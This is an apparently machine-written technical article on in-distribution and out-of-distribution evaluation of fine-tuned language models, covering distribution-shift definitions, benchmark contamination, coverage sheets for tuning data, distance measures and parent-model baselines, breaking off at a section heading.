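# In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Fine-Tuned Language Models

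## What fine-tuning does and what "distribution" means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers usually build one in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems.

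To learn what fine-tuning changed in a model, evaluators commonly divide their tests into two groups. An in-distribution (ID) test uses unseen examples from the same source, task and prompt format as the fine-tuning data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test differs from that data in at least one stated respect. Both terms come from statistics, where they have an exact meaning for a model with one training set. They cause a good deal of confusion when applied to a fine-tuned language model because it has at least two training sets.

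### How a general model becomes a mathematics model

Suppose a team wants to make a general chat model better at competition mathematics. It collects ten thousand problems, an ordinary number for fine-tuning, and trains the model on them. According to Xiao and Zhu (2026) in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a typical fine-tuning set has tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if the examples are good, while pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens. They say that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and fine-tuning activates it.

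The *base model* is the network after pretraining only. The *parent model* is the model a given fine-tuning run starts from, which may or may not be a base model. For example, Alibaba's openly released Qwen2.5 family includes Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has already been instruction-tuned. If the team starts from the Instruct version, that version is the parent, and the effects of its instruction tuning were present before the team's run began. The team saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during the run, and any of them could become the finished model.

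The team can train in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) each example pairs a problem x with a worked solution y, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the sum, over all examples, of

log Pr(y | x),

the log-probability that the model gives to the solution once it has the problem. As Xiao and Zhu explain, only the tokens of the solution count towards this sum. The problem's own tokens serve as context, so the model learns to imitate solutions and gets no direct training in writing problems.

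*Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning* needs no worked solutions. The model writes its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For chat behaviour, the score often comes from a second model trained on human rankings of answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method for mathematics, in which a rule gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. This is called RL with verifiable rewards, a term that *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends to any automatic check, such as unit tests for a program. In the algorithm Wu, Zhang and colleagues use, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward counts relative to the rest of its group. The phrase "the fine-tuning data" is slightly ambiguous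 in RL, because the problems and the scoring rule stay fixed but the solutions come from the model and change as it does.

Afterwards the team runs a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A popular one is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A score means little without the *chance level*, the score expected from blind guessing. This is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and practically zero when the model has to write out a number. If the mathematics model scores 25% on a four-option history test where its parent scored 27%, it has lost almost nothing, because the parent was barely above chance.

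### The classical definition

The distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of an input x and its correct output y. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) state the usual definition in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Training examples come independently from a training distribution, and test examples from a test distribution. The problem is in-distribution if the two distributions are equal and out-of-distribution otherwise.

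When the team shuffles its ten thousand problems and holds back one thousand for testing, it gets the equal case more or less by construction. The unequal case takes in everything else, from the same problems with new names in them to questions about contract law. Yu and colleagues therefore insist that anyone studying OOD generalisation must restrict the kind and size of the shift, since no model can generalise to test data that bears no resemblance at all to its training data. (How far a test lies from the fine-tuning data is a matter for the next section.)

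The distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes which output is right for a given input. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of natural language processing research, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) sort distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In a **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the rule that maps them to correct outputs stays the same. For example, a classifier might learn to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of kitchen goods and then be tested on reviews of headphones. The vocabulary is new, but praise still indicates a favourable review. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), covariate shift in language models appears as unfamiliar vocabulary, style or structure. Training the mathematics model on algebra and testing it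 on geometry would also produce a covariate shift.

In **label shift**, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and a compliment in a mascara review. Similarly, 7/2 equals 3.5 in a school exercise but 3 in a programming language that drops the remainder when dividing whole numbers. Many statisticians call this kind of shift *concept shift* and use "label shift" for a change in how often each label occurs.

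**Full shift** changes both factors. For example, adapting an English-to-French translation system to translate Japanese into German changes the inputs and the rule for what counts as a correct output.

This works well for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but less well for a model whose input and output are both text. Xiao and Zhu treat x and y as separate for convenience, but note that both are parts of one continuous token sequence, so the evaluator chooses where to draw the boundary between p(x) and p(y | x). Prompts blur that boundary further. Adding "this is a mascara review" above the phrase removes the contradiction because the input now differs, which turns a label shift into a covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues point out that prompting routinely does this with changes of task.

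It is also hard to say what p(x) is for ordinary language. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the vagueness of "OOD" in language work to the difficulty of defining a natural distributional model of language. Hupkes and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to estimate the difference between two natural distributions, and that one could argue that training and test sets practically always differ. They still classify shifts by what the experimenter set out to vary. That seems right, because the formula is useful for identifying what changed but much less useful as something to compute.

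### Three distributions instead of two

The more serious difficulty is that the classical definition includes only one training distribution. The mathematics model has two, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, as well as a test distribution, and the term "out of distribution" doesn't identify which pair differs. Hupkes and colleagues use *locus* for the pair of distributions between which the shift occurs. They distinguish four loci, plus a category for experiments that examine several at once.

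The **train–test** locus applies to models with a single, task-specific training stage. To fit this case, the team would have to skip pretraining, train a small network from scratch on algebra problems, and test it on geometry. The classical definition then applies straightforwardly.

In the **finetune train–test** locus, the model has already been through an earlier stage of training, and the shift under study is between the fine-tuning data and the test data. For example, a team might fine-tune a chat model on algebra and test it on geometry. Most people who report an OOD score for a fine-tuned model mean this kind of shift, whether or not they say so.

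In the **pretrain–train** locus, the shift is between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. The general model came from web text, the team tunes it on competition problems, and the test is the held-back thousand from the same collection. This test is in-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but it still measures a kind of generalisation: whether general pretraining helped the model learn mathematics. Hupkes and colleagues use this category only when the final stage has a matched train–test split. If the team also tested on geometry, the experiment would have multiple loci.

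The **pretrain–test** locus usually involves no fine-tuning. Researchers test the base model directly, perhaps with a few solved examples in the prompt, and any shift is between the pretraining text and the test. The locus also includes cases where a model is fine-tuned on more text of the kind it saw in pretraining and then tested on something different.

The evidence is weakest for this last locus. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that a fair number belonged under "assumed shift", meaning that the researchers claimed to test generalisation without examining how the test data related to the training data. Such cases clustered in the pretrain–test locus and had become more common in the preceding years. The likely reason is that pretraining collections are huge and often secret, so nobody outside the developer can check how they relate to the test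 data.

A fine-tuned model has the same problem. For the mathematics model, a set of history questions is about as far out of distribution as a test can be relative to the ten thousand competition problems, but it may not be OOD at all relative to the pretraining text, which probably contains many history books. A good score on it can therefore mean that fine-tuning left old knowledge intact, without anything having generalised from mathematics.

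Yu and colleagues ask how to define distribution shift for a pretrained model, since some of the test data may have appeared in the pretraining data or resemble it. A drop in performance may then reflect the test data's distance from the training and pretraining data combined, rather than its distance from the fine-tuning set, which the evaluator meant to measure. As evidence, they cite experiments in which researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only a single linear layer on top. On a number of OOD tasks, this beat fine-tuning the whole network and even some methods designed for OOD generalisation. Since the model with less fine-tuning did better, its performance on these tasks comes mostly from pretraining.

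Pretraining can help a model, but it can also make the model look more robust than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goal, the form of interaction or some hidden assumption changes.

Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the math-focused counterpart of Qwen2.5-7B, reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly. The evidence that Qwen trained on MATH-500 is indirect, because Wu and colleagues could not search its pretraining data,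 but it is hard to explain the results otherwise.

Suppose the team fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own problems, removes every MATH-500 question from them, and reports MATH-500 as an OOD test. The test could be OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, but the result would provide almost no evidence of generalisation, because the model could reproduce much of the test before fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues recommend using contaminated benchmarks to test memorisation, not as evidence of reasoning.

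### Two remedies and what they cost

Researchers can restore the classical two-distribution setting by controlling all the data. Yu and colleagues describe a modified version of DomainBed, an established protocol for testing OOD methods on images, that discards the pretrained weights and trains every model from scratch. However, training language models from scratch takes a lot of hardware. Xiao and Zhu estimate that a model with tens of billions of parameters generally needs hundreds or thousands of specialised processors.

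Language researchers who take this route therefore work at a small scale. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typing errors, so the researchers can safely say that the model has never seen one, which is rarely possible. They then put a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words. The model processes text character by character, so a typo cannot also change how the text splits into tokens, which would have confounded the comparison.

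*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) applies the same control to the whole sequence of training stages, including "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL. RL reliably carried a skill over to a new kind of context only if pretraining had included at least some exposure to that context. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest OOD tasks. An OOD score after fine-tuning therefore depends on what was in the earlier data, which the experimenters could establish by varying that data directly. But they used models built for the experiment, and the team with the chat model still doesn't know what data its parent model was trained on.

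The other remedy is to use test data newer than the model. Yu and colleagues give the example of ObjectNet, a set of new photographs showing objects in varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, did far worse on it. For mathematics, Wu and colleagues used a generator that produces arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers and operators, and they created the expressions after Qwen2.5's release. Qwen2.5's accuracy on these expressions fell steadily as the number of steps grew, and it showed no sign of recalling answers.

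Wu and colleagues used the newly generated problems to investigate why RL had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. The model might have been so good at mathematics that any reward signal helped, or the training might just have helped it recall memorised answers. On the generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which are given for wrong answers, quickly damaged the model. They conclude that memorisation explains the MATH-500 result.

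The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The new test changed the content as well as the date, because long arithmetic expressions are a different task from competition problems. ObjectNet has the same flaw, since its photographs are new and also taken from unfamiliar angles. The LiveMathBench comparison is better because it compares two collections of mathematics problems.

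Collecting fresh test data costs much less than training a model from scratch, but the data may not stay new. Yu and colleagues warn that ObjectNet's images, or similar ones, may enter later pretraining collections. Even while a test is new, it may closely resemble the training data. A competition problem written last week can't have been in the pretraining data, but many similar problems could have been. Using recent problems therefore rules out word-for-word recall of the test, but doesn't make the test distribution any less similar to the training distribution.

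The team with the chat model can rarely apply the first remedy in full, and the second protects it only partly. It can still compare the tuned model with its parent on the same test, which shows how much of the score was there before fine-tuning. It can also define OOD relative to the fine-tuning set, which it can read, unlike the pretraining data.

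## Stating what the fine-tuning data covers

An evaluator who can read the fine-tuning set should write down what is in it before choosing any tests. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily look at the scores first and then decide that a test was out-of-distribution because the model did well on it.

A *coverage sheet* describes the fine-tuning data under eight headings: task, subject matter, prompt template, answer format, difficulty, language, answer length and source of the answers. Hupkes and colleagues propose a similar form, the "evaluation card", on which researchers mark the motivation for each experiment, the type of generalisation it tests, and the type, source and locus of the shift. The coverage sheet covers only the data, and researchers fill it in before designing the experiments that an evaluation card would summarise.

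To fill in the sheet, the evaluator reads a random sample of a few hundred examples and uses a program to measure what it can across the whole set, such as answer lengths. Each entry should be specific enough for a second person to decide whether a new example fits it. "Mathematics" is too vague because a reader couldn't tell whether it includes geometry proofs.

Suppose a team tunes a chat model on 7,000 grade-school word problems in English. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, reproduce a typical problem of this kind: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The solution works through the steps and ends with "The answer is: 18". The team's sheet might look like this:

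| Entry | What the fine-tuning data contains |
|---|---|
| Task | Solve a word problem; an answer is correct if the final number matches |
| Subject matter | Shopping, cooking, wages and travel; whole numbers, fractions and percentages |
| Prompt template | One fixed instruction, then the problem; no solved examples |
| Answer format | Worked steps, then "The answer is:" and a number |
| Difficulty | Two to eight steps |
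| Language | English |
| Answer length | 40 to 250 tokens |
| Source of the answers | A larger model; the team discarded solutions with a wrong final number |

A test that matches every row is in-distribution. For an OOD test, the evaluator can name the rows that differ.

### Ordering tests by distance

The sheet also roughly orders the tests, from those that change almost nothing to those that change almost everything, and each kind of test measures something different.

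1. **Held-out examples** come from the same collection as the fine-tuning data. Did the model learn the task, or only these particular examples?
2. **The same task from another dataset** changes the authors and their habits. Does the skill depend on quirks of one collection?
3. **The same task with a changed rule or wording** includes GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game in which researchers change the value of the face cards after training. Does the model follow the prompt in front of it or the routine it practised?
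4. **The same task made harder** goes beyond the range in the difficulty row. Does the method still work on longer or more involved problems?
5. **Another task of the same family** calls on similar skills. Did fine-tuning improve something that the tasks share?
6. **An unrelated task** calls on an ability that the data doesn't teach. Did fine-tuning damage it?

The ordering in the middle of this list is partly a matter of convention, since it isn't obvious that a translated problem is closer to the data than a problem with twice as many steps.

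An average over all six kinds answers none of the questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with public training data, on copies of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%. On TrueDetective, a related benchmark, it went from 28.3% to 27.7%. The average gain is about 10 points, which describes neither result, and adding a second set of held-out problems would raise it without any change in the model. (The flat TrueDetective score is itself weak evidence that nothing transferred, because guessing alone would give about 24%.)

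The order ranks tests by how much they change and doesn't predict how low the scores will be. When Spiesberger and colleagues tuned the same model on rewritten versions of half of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accuracy rose by 7.2 points on the other half and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tuned models on 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on HANS, which is designed to catch models that merely look for shared words. The larger models were often at least as accurate on HANS as on the original dataset. However, the researchers had chosen checkpoints by their HANS scores. When they used scores on the original dataset instead, only the largest models still did well on HANS.

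A high score on a distant test may also have little to do with fine-tuning. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts, many of them grouped by what changes, such as difficulty, language or context, and fine-tuned reward models to judge which of two answers is better. A model tuned on Python problems picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions, where guessing gives 50%. Across the 69 shifts, though, accuracy after tuning correlated strongly (r = 0.7) with the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the untuned model assigned the higher probability.

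### Same-task and cross-task results for Llama-2

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested the same models at several distances from their fine-tuning data. They started from Meta's openly released Llama-2-7b and chose five tasks. Two involve writing text: summarising an article, and writing a question that fits a given passage and answer. The other three involve choosing a label: whether a review is positive, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they tuned models on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from a single dataset. They scored written text by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and labels by accuracy. They compared the tuned models with the original Llama-2-7b, usually with a few solved examples in the original model's prompt.

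On in-domain datasets, tuned models with no examples in the prompt generally did better than the parent model did with examples. The exception was review sentiment, where the parent already performed well. More tuning data helped unevenly. On the paraphrase dataset, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.2% as the tuning set grew from 2,000 to 4,000 examples, but another 2,000 brought little gain.

When the task stayed the same but the datasets came from other domains, the results depended on the type of task. The tuned models did worse than the parent on all four datasets that required writing, regardless of how many solved examples the prompt contained. On the label tasks, they consistently beat the parent at paraphrase and inference, and at best matched it on sentiment. Yang and colleagues suggest that label tasks carry over to a new domain more easily because they have a small, fixed set of possible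 outputs, while the range of suitable text changes with the domain.

That is plausible, but the sheet shows another difference between the two groups. The tuning summaries were single sentences from BBC News. One of the new datasets had summaries of several sentences from CNN and the Daily Mail, and another drew on scientific papers, with a paper's title as the target in the printed example. These tests therefore changed both the subject matter and the form or length of the answer. The label tests kept the answer format the same, and Yang and colleagues converted five-point ratings in two datasets to two labels so that they would match. Part of the split may come from how many rows changed, rather than from a deeper difference between writing and labelling.

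Yang and colleagues also tested models tuned on 2,000 examples of one task on other tasks. Models tuned to produce labels scored almost zero on writing tasks, because they mostly answered with labels. Some of this failure came from the prompt templates, which all opened with the same row of hash signs, rather than from the difference between tasks. When the prompts were reworded, a model tuned on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, though it still couldn't write questions. For other pairs of tasks, it was hard to predict whether tuning would help or hurt. Tuning on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on sentence inference, while tuning on BBC summaries raised it.

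The template row should also record whether tuning prompts contain solved examples. When Yang and colleagues included one or two in each prompt during tuning, models tuned on generation tasks generalised better to new domains, and in one case beat the parent model. The same change did not help models tuned on classification tasks.

### New topics and new tasks

The term "out-of-distribution" often covers both new topics and new tasks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests the two separately. Jo fine-tuned models to match the spread of human answers. If 54% of people call education spending a top priority, the model should give that option a probability of about 54%. Jo tuned one copy of Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice survey questions. Jo tuned another copy on data from *Family Feud*, a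 game show in which contestants guess the short answers that 100 people gave to a question.

On unseen survey questions, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions. This distance measures how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, to match the human answers. The *Family Feud* model also improved on unseen questions, but only half as much as on its training questions.

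For the out-of-topic tests, Jo sorted a larger collection of surveys into eight topics, tuned on each topic in turn, and tested on the others. Results improved for almost every combination of tuning and test topics. The largest gains came from tuning on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions, and from tuning on technology and testing on the culture around technology. The topics overlap, with questions about religion sometimes mentioning politics or gender, so these results show generalisation between fairly similar topics.

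The out-of-task results were much less regular. Jo used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and reported changes for 15 subjects chosen at random. Accuracy fell in almost all 15 after tuning on the surveys and rose in all 15 after tuning on *Family Feud*. Yet the surveys are closer to MMLU in answer format, because both require a letter. Jo suspects that training on letters confused the model about letters elsewhere, but says it is unclear how to test this.

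Jo also asked both models eight open questions, 100 times each. The survey model answered much as before. The *Family Feud* model wrote shorter answers, left about one story in three unfinished, and told jokes without punchlines. So the *Family Feud* model got better at one task outside its training data and worse at another. A result from one small model doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that whether the OOD score rises or falls can depend on which unrelated task the evaluator picks.

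### Measuring distance

An evaluator can support the sheet with measurements. Three are common, and each can put a test in the wrong place.

**Text overlap** is the simplest. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a standard version, which takes every 50-character stretch of a test question, starting at each word, and computes

η = (stretches that occur in the training text) / (all stretches).

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if η is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. The evaluator should remove the prompt template before computing η, because a shared instruction would otherwise count as overlap.

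This finds copies well, but a low value doesn't mean that a test is distant from the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for *semantic duplicates*, items that share the logic of a test item in different words. They then ran a common overlap filter, which looks for shared runs of 13 words, on the confirmed duplicates. It removed only 6.09% of them for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.10% for MBPP. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out that translated test items can also escape overlap checks.

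**Embedding distance** compares meaning instead of spelling. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists a and b is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Embeddings work well for telling broad domains apart. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect separation using embedding distances in a pretrained model without fine-tuning. Embeddings can also help predict scores. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines detectors trained to recognise text from one language model and tested on text from another. The detectors did better when the two models' outputs overlapped more in embedding space (r = 0.755).

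Embedding-based measures can miss an obvious shift. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) embedded training and test texts, sorted them into two clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched the real split. Two of the topic shifts scored above 75 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Language shifts scored close to zero, presumably because the embedding model was multilingual and put translations close together.

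The opposite error is to treat texts as close when they exercise different skills. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts closest to MuSR in embedding space, none of which were duplicates, and accuracy on MuSR barely changed. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%.

**Likelihood under the parent model** is the probability that the parent gives to a text, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Using low likelihood as a sign that a text is distant can mislead, because likelihood also depends on length. Zhang and colleagues tested this use with AUROC, the chance that a random OOD text ranks as more distant than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5. With newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data and short film-review sentences as the OOD data, Llama-2's likelihood scored 0.008, meaning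 that in almost every pair, the post had the lower likelihood. The posts were much longer, and every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

Dividing the parent's likelihood by the tuned model's largely removes the effect of length:

S(x) = p_parent(x) / p_tuned(x).

This ratio scored 1.000 on the same data, but it requires the tuned model, so it can't help to choose tests before the run. It also did badly on a case close to the grade-school example. Zhang and colleagues used MetaMath, a version of Llama-2 tuned on mathematics, with competition problems as the in-distribution data and everyday yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark as the OOD data. The ratio scored only 0.13 when applied to the questions alone, compared with 0.75 when applied to the model's answers given the questions. One possible reason for the difference is that SFT usually trains a model on solutions,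 so the probabilities of the questions carry less information about what it learned.

A more basic problem is that the parent's likelihood reflects all the earlier training, whereas the sheet concerns distance from the fine-tuning set alone.

Measuring the rows separately is better than looking for one number. Waldis and colleagues did this for eleven tasks, reporting differences in readability, word count and label frequencies alongside the embedding score. Their argument-similarity task had a large shift in content and almost none in length, while one stance-detection task had large shifts in content, length and labels.

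### Mixed tuning sets and reinforcement learning

Many fine-tuning sets combine several tasks. One sheet for the whole mixture would be too vague to exclude anything, so the evaluator should fill in one for each component and note its share of the examples. A test is in-distribution if it matches every row of a single component's sheet. Suppose a set contains mathematics in English and history in French. A mathematics test in French is OOD because neither component combines that subject with that language.

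Small components of the fine-tuning data can also affect test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were rewritten MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, these models were tested on MuSR problems that had no rewritten version in the set, and they scored 10 to 11 points higher than models tuned without any MuSR material. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse. A data mixture's documentation is also not enough to establish what the mixture contains. The same researchers found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in the RL data for Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected the data.

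Broad mixtures also leave fewer unrelated tasks. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning on many tasks made a model better at following prompts in general. If a model learns from the data to follow many kinds of instructions, a new instruction alone hardly makes a test unrelated.

For an RL run, the rows for subject matter, template, difficulty and language stay the same as in SFT, and the scoring rule belongs under "task". Answer format, length and source need more care, because the model writes the answers and they can change during the run. The evaluator can sample answers from the parent and the finished checkpoint, and record both. A held-out test consists of new problems from the same pool, with the same template and scoring rule.

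Two runs that otherwise look identical can differ in the source of their answers. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) compares the answers in several datasets with models' own answers to the same problems. A statistic calculated from the tokens distinguished the two kinds of answers, and a few unusual tokens accounted for most of the difference. Style tends to appear in conjunctions and transitional words, while grammar largely determines the other words. An SFT run on another author's solutions can therefore train a model on unfamiliar text even when the problems are familiar. An RL run on the same problems begins with text that the parent model already produces.

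### Eight tests for the grade-school model

The team can now compare candidate tests with its sheet.

| Candidate test | Rows that change | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 problems held back from the 7,000 | None | Held-out examples |
| Grade-school word problems by another publisher | Subject matter, slightly | Same task, another dataset |
| Held-back problems in which "a dozen" means ten | Task | Same task, changed rule |
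| Held-back problems translated into French | Language | Same task, changed wording |
| Competition problems from the MATH benchmark | Difficulty, subject matter, answer length | Same task, harder |
| Writing a new word problem with a given answer | Task, template, answer format | Another task of the same family |
| Yes/no questions from BoolQ | Almost all except language | Unrelated task |
| MMLU | Varies by subject | Mixed; needs splitting |

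The French test shows why the team shouldn't classify tests by a single measurement. Text overlap would place the test very far from the fine-tuning data, while a multilingual embedding would place it very close. Only one row of the sheet changes, and the test measures whether the model can still do the same arithmetic in another language.

The competition problems in MATH take more steps than those in the fine-tuning set, and they also include topics that never appear in it. If the score falls, the team can't tell whether the longer solutions or the new topics caused it. Shopping and cooking problems with ten or twelve steps would test difficulty more cleanly.

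Writing a word problem requires much the same arithmetic as solving one, so the two tasks belong to the same family. But writing problems is further from the fine-tuning data than it seems, because SFT trains the model only to solve them.

BoolQ is unrelated to MetaMath's fine-tuning data, but a low score on it could reflect the format of the model's answers rather than a lack of knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it wrote that 30 of the 50 states have them, calculated that this was 60%, and finished with "The answer is: 30". The response contained the relevant information but followed the format of the model's training answers.

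The team should report MMLU's mathematics questions separately from its law and medicine questions rather than combine them into one OOD score. The mathematics questions test arithmetic that the fine-tuning data covers, though in a different answer format, while the law and medicine questions test knowledge that the word problems don't teach. In a combined score, a gain in mathematics could hide a loss in law.

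## Choosing the model to compare with and the abilities that count

Suppose the grade-school model answers 62% of MMLU's law questions correctly. The word problems it was fine-tuned on contain no law, and the team can't tell from the score alone whether fine-tuning helped, hurt or made no difference. The team needs a second model to compare with, and needs to know which abilities that model already had.

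### Why the parent is the baseline

The case for using the parent model has three steps.

1. The fine-tuning data doesn't teach the unrelated task.
2. So the tuned model inherited most of what it can do on that task.
3. So its raw score mostly reflects the parent, while the change from the parent's score reflects the fine-tuning.

Suppose two teams fine-tune different chat models on the same word problems. Model A falls from 70% to 62% on law questions, and model B goes from 45% to 46%. Anyone who wants legal answers should still choose model A. But fine-tuning made A worse at law, and a reader who saw only the final scores would probably think that A's fine-tuning had gone better than B's.

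The claim about inheritance is the weak point, because fine-tuning sometimes helps on tasks that the data doesn't seem to teach. For example, it helped Jo's *Family Feud* model on MMLU and Yang and colleagues' summary model on sentence inference. Models tuned on mathematics can also score much higher on ACPBench, a set of planning questions. The training and test tasks may share a skill, or fine-tuning may have made the model better at showing an ability it already had.

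These cases limit the argument but don't overturn it. If the parent scores 27% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, and the tuned model scores 45%, only 2 of the tuned model's 20 points above chance were there before the run, and it would be wrong to call the ability inherited. But the team learns this by testing the parent. It should check whether the ability was inherited rather than assume it, and the parent is the right baseline whatever the result.

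Comparing the tuned model with its parent shows how much the score changed but not why. If the team suspects that any further training would have had the same effect, it can tune a second copy of the parent on the same amount of other data and compare the two tuned copies. Comparing with the base model instead measures the effect of all the tuning since pretraining, including the developer's instruction tuning, for which the team isn't responsible.

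### Four criteria

Some abilities make better tests of what fine-tuning preserved than others. An ability counts as pretraining-acquired, and as a fair subject for an unrelated-task test, if it meets four criteria:

1. The parent model scores above chance on it.
2. The ability shows under several different prompts.
3. The fine-tuning data doesn't teach it.
4. The base model has it too.

A test can show that tuning damaged an ability only if the untuned model scored above chance on it. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tuned some copies of a small open model on writing tasks and others on classification tasks. The copies tuned on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their score on writing, relative to the untuned model. For those tuned on writing, classification scores changed by an average of only 0.3%. As Sun and Dredze point out, the untuned model was already guessing on the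 classification tasks, so its scores there had little room to fall. The results therefore don't show that training on writing does less harm.

**Testing with several prompts** can reveal an ability that a single question format would miss. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model becomes able to retrieve facts during pretraining. The model could complete a sentence or fill in a blank with the right fact after about 70,000 training steps. It needed 85,000 steps for open questions and 99,000 for multiple choice, and it couldn't reliably verify statements until a later stage of pretraining on long texts. An evaluator who tested only verification before then would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the facts.

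**The fine-tuning data should not teach the ability.** If it does, a higher score may just mean that training worked, and the test can't show whether the model kept its old knowledge. In most cases, the coverage sheet is enough to check this.

A base model may fail a test of an ability it has, because it has learned to continue text and may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Sun and Dredze therefore put four solved examples in the prompt when they tested untuned checkpoints. The parent model's scores are enough to establish that an ability is inherited, but connecting it to pretraining requires the base model's scores.

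The table applies the criteria to the grade-school run, assuming the parent is an instruction-tuned chat model. The last column gives what one would expect of a recent general model, which the team should confirm by testing.

| Ability | Forms to test | Do the word problems teach it? | Does the base model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Completion, open questions, multiple choice | No | Yes, for facts that appear often in text |
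| Translation | Both directions, several wordings | No | Usually, for widely written languages |
| Arithmetic | Bare sums, word problems | Yes | Usually |
| Code | Short functions that must pass unit tests | No | Usually |
| Instruction following | Requests with checkable limits, such as a word count | Only one fixed instruction | In part |
| Refusal | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones | No | Not reliably |

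Factual recall, translation and code should meet all four criteria if the parent model scores above chance on them. Translation needs a check for each pair of languages, because a model may translate French well and Yoruba very poorly. Code scores are slightly harder to interpret than the other two. Training on word problems teaches a model to work in ordered steps, which might help with programming, so an unchanged score could be a small loss offset by a small gain.

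Arithmetic is a poor test of what this model kept from its base model, because the word problems in the training data teach arithmetic. The base model can probably do arithmetic already, but after this run nobody could separate what the model kept from what it learned. Arithmetic would be a good choice for a team tuning a model on French poetry.

Refusal means declining a harmful request. The test must also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The base model's responses need careful marking, since it may respond to a request for a bomb recipe by continuing with more requests, which is neither complying nor refusing. Chat models mostly learn to refuse during tuning after pretraining, so refusal is inherited but not pretraining-acquired. The team should still test it, since users will care about losing a safeguard wherever it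 came from.

### Instruction following and late pretraining

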